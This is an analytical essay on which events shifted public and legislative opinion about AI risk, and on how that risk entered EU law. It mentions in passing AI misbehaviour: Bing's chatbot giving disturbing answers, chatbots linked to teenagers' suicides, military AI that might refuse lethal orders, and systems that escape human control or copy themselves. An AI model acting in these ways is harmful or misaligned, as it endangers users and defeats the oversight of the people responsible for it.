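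Reputational, legal, competitive and security risks from AI can all reduce a company's profits without threatening human survival. An executive who privately put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and one who put it at zero could therefore sign identical filings. Anthropic did warn investors about existential risk in its 2026 prospectus, but for Anthropic this is also a business risk, because it makes the kind of system that might cause the harm.

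## Which events moved opinion?

Companies and newspapers both paid far more attention to AI's risks after 2022. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November is a good explanation for the increase, but it is much harder to show that ChatGPT, or any other single event, made people more afraid of catastrophe.

### A test for an event's effect

People often credit an event with changing minds simply because they remember it well. A stricter test has three conditions:

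- A series that researchers measure in the same way before and after the event changes soon after it.
- No rival event explains the change equally well.
- People name the event as a reason for what they now think or do.

A newspaper might publish more articles on AI after a chatbot launch because a government announced an AI law in the same week. The reasons people give for changing their minds help to show which event was responsible. But people misremember those reasons, so their accounts are weak evidence if nothing measurable changed.

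An event can change how much attention AI gets, which risk people name, or how worried they are. Suppose a newspaper goes from 10 articles on AI a month to 100, and a fifth are about danger in both months. Its readers now see 20 articles about danger instead of two, but the newspaper isn't presenting AI as any more dangerous.

News coverage is the most continuous record available, because it appears daily and polls are only occasional. But it is an imperfect guide to what practitioners think, since executives and doctors rarely write it.

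### AlphaGo

The longest series comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), which covers more than 3 million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016. Over 8,000 paragraphs mentioned AI or robots, and three online workers labelled each one for optimism and for particular hopes and fears. Coverage of AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years, but the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

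The rise in coverage therefore began years before Musk's warnings. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but they point to the revival of neural networks and to a front-page story about a meeting of AI scientists at Asilomar in California. The meeting was part of a study that Horvitz had co-chaired.

The researchers' figures on loss of control rest on only 231 mentions in 30 years, and they counted a paragraph if even one worker saw the fear in it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, another concern, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express that concern. The direction of the trend is therefore more reliable than its size. They also found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, so the trend probably does not just reflect the habits of one newspaper's editors.

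DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, too close to the end of the data series to show an effect. But an earlier match suggests that a famous game can change what people associate with AI. Chess became one of the subjects most closely tied to AI coverage in the late 1990s, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

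AlphaGo drew the attention of some leaders, but there is no good evidence that it made professionals in general more worried. Days after the match, South Korea's government announced about $860 million for AI research. President Park Geun-hye, who worried about falling behind, credited the "AlphaGo shock". Henry Kissinger worried about AI's effect on human understanding, and his 2018 essay grew out of a talk about the program.

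AI risk was not a regular subject of business news in 2016. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) found that 0.31 per cent of *Wall Street Journal* articles that year contained both an AI term and a word such as "danger" or "threat".

### Two scandals in one weekend

On 17 March 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The next day, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona.

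Monthly or yearly article counts cannot separate the effects of two events a day apart. AI coverage seems to have been unusually high in 2018. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites one study in which 40 per cent of mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from the final year, and another that found a decline after 2018. But Google employees also protested against Project Maven that year, and Europe's data protection law took effect, so the high coverage cannot be attributed to either scandal alone.

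A narrower survey question gives better evidence about the Uber crash. The American Automobile Association regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018. The Uber crash may not explain all of this rise, because a Tesla driver using the car's Autopilot system also died in March 2018. The rise also only partly reversed an earlier fall from 78 per cent in early 2017. The Uber crash probably made people more afraid of self-driving cars, but nothing suggests that this fear spread to AI in general.

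The Cambridge Analytica scandal mainly affected which risks people named. Members of Congress cited it as their reason for questioning Zuckerberg in April 2018. Many people probably did not see it as an AI story, because the complaint was that a company had taken their data, regardless of what software it then used.

### ChatGPT and the six months after it

ChatGPT meets the first condition more clearly than AlphaGo or the scandals of 2018. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*, covering the six months on either side of the launch. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, a little over sixfold, although they report a tenfold rise in their abstract. Even sixfold may be slightly too high, because one of their three search terms was "ChatGPT", which had no relevant results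 before the product existed, and their Google searches may have favoured recent pages.

They then used software to label semantic frames, which are standard situations with roles. The verb "warn", for example, evokes the Warning frame, which has a speaker and a topic. This meaning of "frame" is narrower than Entman's, but it let a computer search 49,120 sentences for passages about danger. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and Warning became three times as common relative to other frames.

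Two people also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent.

The number of articles rose more than sixfold, while the share that touched on danger rose by about a fifth. Readers therefore saw far more about AI's dangers mainly because there were more articles about AI. Much of the new material on danger concerned specific uses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Vague references to the threat of AI also roughly doubled as a share of the danger-related sentences, but they did not necessarily mean extinction.

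Part of the change may also come from a different mix of sites. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before the launch, and the five Indian sites had published very little on AI until then. If these sites wrote about danger more often than the others, the overall share would have risen even without any journalist changing their approach.

Professionals cited new AI systems as a reason their feelings had changed. Anthis and colleagues found that more of their interviewees struggled to keep up with AI in 2023 than in 2021, and that this concern had grown after the launch of ChatGPT and similar systems. Diana, a data scientist with eight years' experience in AI, said of talking to a chatbot, "I love it, but it scares me at the same time."

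The second condition, that no rival event explains the change, is the one ChatGPT fails. The later of the two periods that Ryazanov and colleagues compared ran until 31 May 2023, so it contained all of these events:

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Launch |
| 6–7 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot Bard, and Microsoft launches a new version of its search engine Bing | Launch |
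| 17 February | Microsoft limits use of Bing's chatbot after it gives disturbing answers | Product failure |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Launch |
| 22 March | The pause letter | Warning |
| 1 May | The *New York Times* reports that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google | Warning |
| 4 May | White House officials meet the heads of AI companies | Government action |
| 16 May | Altman testifies to the Senate | Warning and government action |
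| 30 May | The extinction statement | Warning |

The threefold rise in Warning could have begun in December, when few famous people were issuing warnings, or in April, when many were. Comparing two six-month blocks cannot show which, and the researchers do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language. Polls have the same problem. Americans' concern rose between December 2022 and August 2023, but almost all the events happened between those dates.

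Weekly counts of news articles come closer to an answer, but still leave at least two candidate events for each jump in coverage. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, sorted 24,827 English-language articles from 703 outlets by subject. Articles on companies' new technology peaked in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023, which they tentatively link to Bard and Bing. Articles on regulation and security jumped in the week of 7 May, which they link to the White House meeting. But Bing's strange answers became news in the middle of the February peak, and Hinton's departure had made headlines three days before the White House meeting.

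Xian and colleagues also found that 66 per cent of the articles were neutral in tone and 28 per cent positive. This can be consistent with the growing talk of danger on the free news sites, because a journalist can report a warning in a neutral tone, and about an eighth of the articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. Articles on regulation and security were much less positive than those on business.

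Hinton's departure is especially hard to treat as a separate cause. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did. The models' progress had changed his mind, so his warning was partly an effect of the technology that was attracting wider attention. New products prompted researchers to warn of danger, and those warnings led journalists to write about it. Hinton probably influenced which risks people discussed, because he talked about loss of control and no longer had an employer to protect. Measuring that influence would require counting articles on loss of control each week and checking how many mentioned him.

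### A boardroom, a Chinese model and two lawsuits

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within a week. Xian and colleagues stopped collecting articles on 18 November, so their series covers almost none of the episode. Anthis and colleagues analysed the language of 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and found "ousted" and "altman" among the five words closest in meaning to their topic for OpenAI. Journalists clearly came to associate the company with the boardroom dispute.

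The OpenAI board crisis drew attention to who controls a leading AI company. The board accused Sam Altman of not being consistently candid and did not announce that OpenAI had built something dangerous. Whether the crisis made anyone more afraid of AI has not been measured.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, because investors suspected that strong AI might need fewer expensive chips than they had assumed. Share prices are a continuous series, the fall was sudden, and investors named DeepSeek as the cause. The episode therefore comes close to meeting all three conditions, although the investors' fear was commercial.

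DeepSeek's effect on views of safety is less clear. Several governments restricted the app over privacy or security concerns, so it did influence which near-term risks officials named. It may also have encouraged politicians to talk about beating China instead of preventing accidents. But Donald Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 came out, and the Paris summit followed in February. Any of these events could explain why officials talked less about safety that year.

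In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI. Both boys had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Garcia and Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. These cases led to product changes more directly than most events in the AI debate. OpenAI introduced parental controls that month, and Character.AI later stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

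The large news studies could hardly have detected the lawsuits' effect on coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, analysed 12,385 articles from six countries, but their collection ends in October 2024, the month of the first suit. Harm from people's interactions with AI, such as unsafe use or over-reliance, was the least covered of seven kinds of risk, appearing in 9.3 per cent of those articles. Shen covers all of 2025, but Shen's method produced no separate series for this kind of harm, or for failures and loss of control. The lawsuits put a new risk on the agenda of senators and companies, but how far they changed general news coverage is unknown.

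### Launches, warnings and harms compared

Launches are the events most likely to have increased attention. The share of *Wall Street Journal* articles that Shen counted reached 7.70 per cent in 2025, about 25 times its level in 2016, and it rose most sharply after 2022. Some of this growth reflects wider use of AI rather than concern about it, because an article on a bank's new AI tools would count if it also mentioned the risk of a recession.

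Anthis and colleagues draw on the theory that a frame spreads when it fits people's own experience. This helps to explain why launches matter so much. Before ChatGPT, most people had to take someone's word for what AI could do. Afterwards they could try it themselves, and a salesman or lawyer who had watched a chatbot write a contract had a reason to listen to claims about the future, whether hopeful or frightening.

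Hearing warnings at length can change people's views substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and 96 per cent of those who answered afterwards thought the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But the audience was not typical, since its median estimate was already 50 per cent before the event, and the change may not have lasted.

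Most people encounter warnings through headlines, and some stop listening. Sergio, a software engineer whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed, said that when he hears "catastrophic" or other big words, "I switch off completely". Warnings of extinction also did not dominate the news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to list and categorise the harms in free English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, 7.24 per cent mentioned existential risk, compared with 50.6 per cent for societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 per cent for legal risks and threats to people's rights.

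These figures are approximate. The model's classifications often differed from those of human readers, so Allaham and colleagues reported only the six categories for which it found at least 70 per cent of the cases that people had identified. They also pooled nearly three years of articles, which could hide a short surge in May and June 2023. Even so, existential risk was a small part of the coverage over a period that included the most famous warnings.

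Documented harms seem to have more influence on which risks people name. They involve an identifiable victim and often a company that could have acted differently, which makes it easier to demand a remedy. But journalists choose which harms to report. In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues found discrimination and toxic content in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning US outlets and 24.9 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets wrote about Google's image generator depicting the founding fathers as people of colour, while the left-leaning ones wrote about police arresting a pregnant woman after facial recognition software wrongly matched her to a suspect. Both groups were worried about biased AI, but they would probably support quite different laws.

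Governments also create news about risk when they act. Shen tracked articles on misinformation day by day and found that most peaks followed policy news, including the EU's AI Act, US executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. The "misinformation" label is misleading because the articles were almost as much about misuse and economic harm, and "AI policy" would describe them better. A warning can therefore affect coverage twice, first when someone issues it and again if a government responds.

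Some ideas about AI are also harder for events to change. Anthis and colleagues think decades of films have firmly established the picture of AI as a humanlike machine. But people have not settled whether a chatbot is a tool, an assistant or a friend, and research on framing suggests that unsettled questions are easier to influence. If so, a lawsuit over a teenager's death could change how people see companion chatbots more easily than another warning could change how they imagine superintelligence. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and did not test the effects of any event.

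The COVID-19 pandemic rarely appears on lists like this one, but Diana, one of their interviewees, hoped it had been an "eye opener" for others in her field, because models failed when their assumptions stopped being true. She said many of those assumptions had rested on correlations rather than cause and effect. She complained that people still only wanted to predict, and that nobody could evaluate the new language models with hard science.

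## Does the way elites describe AI affect what legislators pay attention to?

Legislators talk about AI far more than they did in 2016, and some now cite the industry's warnings when they propose to restrict AI. A large experiment in the United States shows that the content of a message can get more of their attention. It is much harder to show that elites affect which danger legislators worry about, and harder still to show that elites affect how legislators vote.

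### More talk and more witnesses

Legislators' attention to AI began growing before ChatGPT and the extinction statement. Mentions of AI in the Congressional Record, the official account of debates in the US Congress, more than tripled from the 2017–2018 Congress to the next, according to the AI Index (2021), an annual review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The rise continued after ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counted 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times as many as in 2016.

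Members of Congress also proposed more bills related to AI, with 88 in 2022 and 181 in 2023 (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*). None of these totals shows what prompted the politicians or what worried them. A senator's mention of AI counts the same whether the senator wants research money for a home state or fears extinction.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of witnesses on AI at congressional hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Industry's share grew from 13 to 37 per cent, making it the largest group, while academia's fell to 15 per cent. (The 13 per cent must refer to a later year or a longer period, since 13 per cent of five is less than one person.) Executives therefore had many more chances to present their view in person. But committees choose their witnesses, so a chairman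 who already worries about AI may invite people who share that worry.

### An experiment on 7,300 offices

An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who receives which message. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports one from late 2021, in which two political scientists at Purdue University worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators.

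The emails came in six versions. Each contained a story, neutral information from experts, or only some background on the think tank, and each stressed either technological and economic competition or AI's ethical and social effects. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to an online seminar that December.

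Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for the seminar, or attended it. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. The researchers regard the two as equally effective. The ethical frame worked as well as the economic one for offices of both parties.

These are relative increases. If 50 offices in every 1,000 had responded to the background email, a 34 per cent increase would mean 67. The background email linked to the think tank's website, so some of the extra clicks may only reflect that people would rather read about a wrongful arrest than about an organisation.

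A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. An aide may have opened the email, and a legislator who opposes regulation may read a fact sheet to prepare a rebuttal. Clicking is quick and commits nobody to anything, whereas a politician can lose donors or the party's support over a vote.

Offices in well-staffed legislatures engaged more with the emails, probably because they had someone to read them. Offices in states with little experience of AI policy also engaged more, so messages may matter most early on, when legislators have heard little about the subject.

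This is good evidence that an unsolicited message can draw attention to AI, but only indirect evidence about executives who warn of extinction. The sender was a think tank, the fieldwork was done a year before ChatGPT, and neither frame was about catastrophe. A famous speaker with a frightening subject might draw much more attention than an email, though repeated alarm might draw less because some people stop listening.

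### Congress and the public on Twitter

The experiment tested one message at a time. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) covers three years of ordinary debate, from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence.

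He then used keyword lists to find three frames: economic innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries. One message could contain several. Because interest in AI was rising everywhere, two series could rise together without either influencing the other. Schiff therefore used models that account for each series' own trend, and asked whether members of Congress tweeted unusually often about AI in weeks when the public did.

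The table shows what happened in Congress when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Frame | Average weekly tweets by Congress | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages about AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Economic innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
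| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that public discussion influenced members of Congress only when it was about AI in general or its economic side. A second model, which tested whether public tweets came before congressional ones, showed the same pattern. There, public tweeting explained 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress had no such influence on the public.

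The contrast between economics and ethics is uncertain. The difference between 0.46 and 0.26 extra tweets is smaller than its margin of error, as estimated from the p-values. The public may have influenced Congress on ethics too, but the study may have been too small to detect it, since members of Congress sent fewer than seven tweets a week about AI in total. Schiff also warns that some outside event could have prompted both groups to tweet. People who use the hashtag #AI are probably more enthusiastic about technology than most voters.

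The study did not measure elites separately. It found that the share of Congress's tweets about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half in three years, while the share among the public rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent. Members of Congress therefore probably did not get their interest in ethics from public tweets. They may have got it from researchers, campaigners or journalists, or from companies such as Google, which published its AI principles in 2018. Schiff (2022) judged in an earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, that the US agenda on AI remained "primarily expert-driven". That is consistent with elites influencing how AI is framed, though it doesn't identify which elites.

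### Six hearings in the Senate

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied what one group of senators heard. A subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024, including the one at which Altman proposed licences. The later hearings covered principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach read roughly 15 hours of testimony and grouped short passages by theme.

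According to Leach, witnesses from industry relied on three assumptions, which senators then took up:

- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Altman said OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification.
- **AI is inevitable.** William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."
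- **American AI serves American values.** The head of a deepfake-detection company warned against copying China's regulations, and Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that strengthens open markets and democracy.

The cancer example fits Leach's account well, but the other two are less convincing. Senator Cory Booker used the genie image at the first hearing, before Dally used it at the third. Coons also spoke at the first hearing, long before the head of the deepfake-detection company testified at the fifth. These senators may have already held the assumptions. People outside industry shared them too. The most extravagant estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed the pause letter.

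Leach also overstates how far industry dominated. The paper describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten of sixteen as industry witnesses, but its appendix lists 21 people, eight of whom spoke only for technology companies. The ten seem to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, both well-known critics of how companies develop AI. The other witnesses included three representatives of media companies, a state election official, and former employees of OpenAI and Google.

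Even so, nobody on the list represented a trade union or a civil rights organisation, and nobody testified as a victim of an AI system. Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google, appeared only at the last hearing.

Blumenthal's remarks show that a legislator can accept a description of AI risk without accepting the remedy proposed with it. He thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, so he shared many of the fears of the pause letter's signers, but he did not accept the pause. Leach argues that the belief in inevitability made senators unwilling to limit the companies. That claim is too strong for Blumenthal, who proposed a licensing system with the Republican Josh Hawley in September 2023.

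The analysis is one person's reading. Leach set out to find assumptions that favour industry and chose examples to illustrate them. Leach did not count how often witnesses or senators contradicted those assumptions, or compare the hearings with others at which fewer executives spoke. The paper is useful evidence of what senators said in public, but it can't show who persuaded whom.

### Schumer's closed forums

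Some of the groups missing from Blumenthal's hearings met senators in private. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Guests at the first included Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Gates, Pichai, Nadella, Huang and Schmidt. The leaders of the main US union federation, a teachers' union, a screenwriters' union and a civil rights coalition also attended.

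The other eight forums each had a theme:

- innovation
- the workforce
- high-impact uses, such as health care and finance
- elections and democracy
- privacy and liability
- transparency and copyright
- "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios"
- national security

Only one of the Senate's eight themed sessions was about catastrophic risk, and its guests disagreed about that risk. Bengio and Russell attended, but so did Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who considers fears of extinction exaggerated. This programme is some evidence against the claim that the executives' warnings in May 2023 pushed near-term risks off the Senate's agenda.

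Schumer said every guest at the first forum raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. We learn little from this, because Huang and a union leader could both agree while wanting quite different laws. The discussions were private, so nobody can compare what the executives said with what senators said afterwards, as Leach did for the public hearings.

### What legislators told pollsters

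Surveys of politicians focus mostly on near-term risks. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait. When asked to choose between two statements, 73 per cent chose the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, and the rest chose the one that called its benefits for innovation tremendous. Legislators from both parties gave similar answers. Only about 2 per cent of those invited took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

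The legislators also ranked the groups they considered most important to listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, both parties on average ranked academics second. An executive's warning may therefore influence Republicans more than Democrats, while the same warning from a professor might influence both.

Hatz and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected officials from US counties, cities and towns in spring 2022, and about 500 again in May and June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, with the largest rise among Republicans, from 43 to 68 per cent. Most officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83 per cent), misinformation (69 per cent) and political polarisation (59 per cent) by 2050.

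The main finding closest to a measure of catastrophic worry comes from a question about AI's overall effect up to 2100. The share expecting a negative effect rose from 35 to 55 per cent, and the share expecting a positive one fell from 37 to 22 per cent. The change is large, but an official could expect a negative effect because of lost jobs or damage to democracy. The second survey also ran in the same weeks as Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, six months after ChatGPT came out. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

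British members of Parliament were more optimistic. YouGov surveyed 108 of them between 3 and 31 May 2023 for *MP survey 2023* (2023), published by Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. Of these, 44 per cent were optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Carter, in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*, adds that 27 per cent were more pessimistic than optimistic and that 63 per cent did not expect the effects to be fairly distributed. Almost all the fieldwork came before the extinction statement of 30 May. Repeating the same questions afterwards would have helped test the statement's effect.

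### Politicians who repeat the warnings

Without such a survey, the best evidence of legislators' attention to catastrophic risk is their own statements. *What Washington says about AGI*, a review published in January 2026, used one language model to search for statements on AI by every member of Congress and another to score them. It found about 20 members who took artificial general intelligence seriously, and no substantial remarks on AI from 151. The author calls the scores noisy, and a search like this will miss some statements.

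The review also shows why belief in powerful AI should be counted separately from fear of catastrophe. Of the 21 members it lists as taking the technology seriously, seven worried only or mainly about losing a race with China. Executives who told Congress that AI would soon be extremely powerful may have persuaded some members to speed up its development.

Several of the other legislators named their sources. Representative Debbie Wasserman Schultz said that people who helped create the technology call it an existential threat, and that Congress might want to listen. Donald Beyer, another Democrat, cited Geoffrey Hinton. At a House hearing, Representative Jill Tokuda told Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is among the largest existential threats. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes this exchange. It also quotes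 Republican Dusty Johnson, who suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members.

Campaigners have had a visible influence in Britain too. The MP who opened a December 2025 debate on AI safety thanked two members of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt frontier AI development, for helping to prepare the debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025). More than 100 parliamentarians have also backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems, citing fears about superintelligence (*Scores of UK parliamentarians join call to regulate most powerful AI systems*).

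The clearest use of the industry's words came from Senator Bernie Sanders. In September 2026 he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and argued that the leaders of the major AI companies acknowledge they are losing control of the technology (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). Common Dreams quotes a similar remark about "the very people building this technology". Sanders has criticised large companies for decades, so the industry's warnings may have only given him a better argument for restrictions he already wanted. They do seem to have influenced how he framed the issue, since he could have objected to AI only because of jobs or inequality.

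Sanders accepted the executives' description of the danger but proposed a remedy that none of them wanted. His proposal is evidence against the view that the warnings reliably produce rules that suit the companies.

Legislators still have other concerns about AI alongside fear of catastrophe. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional discussion that April which turned to existential fears. Members also raised concerns about fake pornography, military AI that might refuse on moral grounds to take lethal action, and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots.

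This attention could be a response to events rather than speeches. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributes Congress's interest in September 2026 to the attacks in its title. It also reports that OpenAI was pressing congressional offices for safety rules that month. A member who became alarmed then could have been reacting to the attacks, to OpenAI or to both.

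### From attention to votes

A 2019 Idaho law is the closest thing to evidence that reframing an issue can win votes. The bill concerned software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. According to Jacobson and colleagues, supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The bill's Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed different factors, and both parties backed the bill. One of the bill's strongest supporters was a lobbyist for the bail industry, whose business the software threatened.

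But besides changing the argument, the sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, so some legislators may have preferred the weaker bill. The study also covered only bills that became law, so it cannot show how often a new frame fails.

Research on other subjects is another reason not to treat legislators' engagement as support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. A vivid account of an AI disaster could likewise hold legislators' attention but make them less likely to support the proposed law, perhaps because the problem seems too large for a state to solve.

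A randomized experiment would be a better way to find out. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly chose which state legislators would receive research on pending proposals and then measured their support. Researchers could do the same with a bill on frontier AI, randomly choosing which legislators hear the danger described as extinction and which hear it described as fraud. Without such a test, we can't tell whether a senator who quotes Altman and then votes for a safety bill would have voted for it anyway.

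## How did competing views of AI risk enter actual laws?

The EU and California have written fear of catastrophe into law, mostly by requiring the makers of the largest models to test them, report accidents and publish safety plans. None of the lawmakers discussed below adopted the pause demanded in the March 2023 letter or the licences that Altman proposed that May. Concern about near-term harm produced far more laws, some of which give victims stronger rights. A warning that came before a law did not necessarily cause it, so judging its influence also requires looking at who lobbied, what the law covers and what else was happening at the time.

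### The EU regulates uses, then models

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 was designed to address near-term risk and borrowed from product safety law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes a system of bans and conformity checks in which a company's duties depend on the risk its product poses. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a firm selling high-risk software, such as a program that ranks job applicants, would have to manage its risks, let people oversee it and meet standards of accuracy and security before adding the CE mark.

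The proposed EU AI Act did not suit models without a particular purpose. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) points out that the proposal came before ChatGPT. But members of the European Parliament were already debating general-purpose AI in the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), in which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory describes lobbying over the Act. The gap in the law therefore became an issue before the warnings of 2023.

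In March 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. In April they and ten colleagues answered the pause letter. They shared some of its concerns, rejected its more alarmist statements and promised rules for very powerful AI. Their reply is the best evidence that the warnings reached the people writing the Act. But in the position it adopted in June, Parliament asked developers of foundation models (general models that others can adapt) to address risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, all of which AI could already harm.

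Companies lobbied EU institutions heavily on AI. From January to mid-October 2023, members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with companies or trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97, including 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Corporate Europe Observatory compiled these figures from public records, which omit undeclared meetings, and meeting counts cannot show who persuaded whom.

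The group's documents show more about what companies wanted. In March, Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate the risk of applications and "not the technology", an argument OpenAI had made just before releasing ChatGPT. Under such a law, a bank using a model to assess loans would have duties, but the model's developer might have none. In May, about a week after asking the US Senate to require licences, Altman said OpenAI would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply. He later withdrew the threat.

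Some European companies wanted lighter rules too. At a meeting on 9 November 2023, Germany, France and Italy turned against regulating foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the session two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes the change to pressure from two start-ups, Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral. The three governments then proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). They argued that the risk lay in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, as Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reports. Microsoft had made the same argument, although the three governments hoped to help its competitors.

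The deal negotiators reached in December nevertheless created what *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls a parallel track for general-purpose AI. Developers must document all such models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

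The December deal included rules on foundation models, although Corporate Europe Observatory had concluded in November that big technology companies had largely succeeded in preventing them. The companies did win concessions. For example, Microsoft had wanted to remove references to independent experts, and the Act lets developers do the testing themselves.

### A missing comma

*Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the EU AI Act reproduced by the European Commission, lists the dangers that count as systemic. They include AI that helps people make weapons, escapes human control or copies itself, as well as bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. The recital says that "international approaches" had identified the need to pay attention to these risks.

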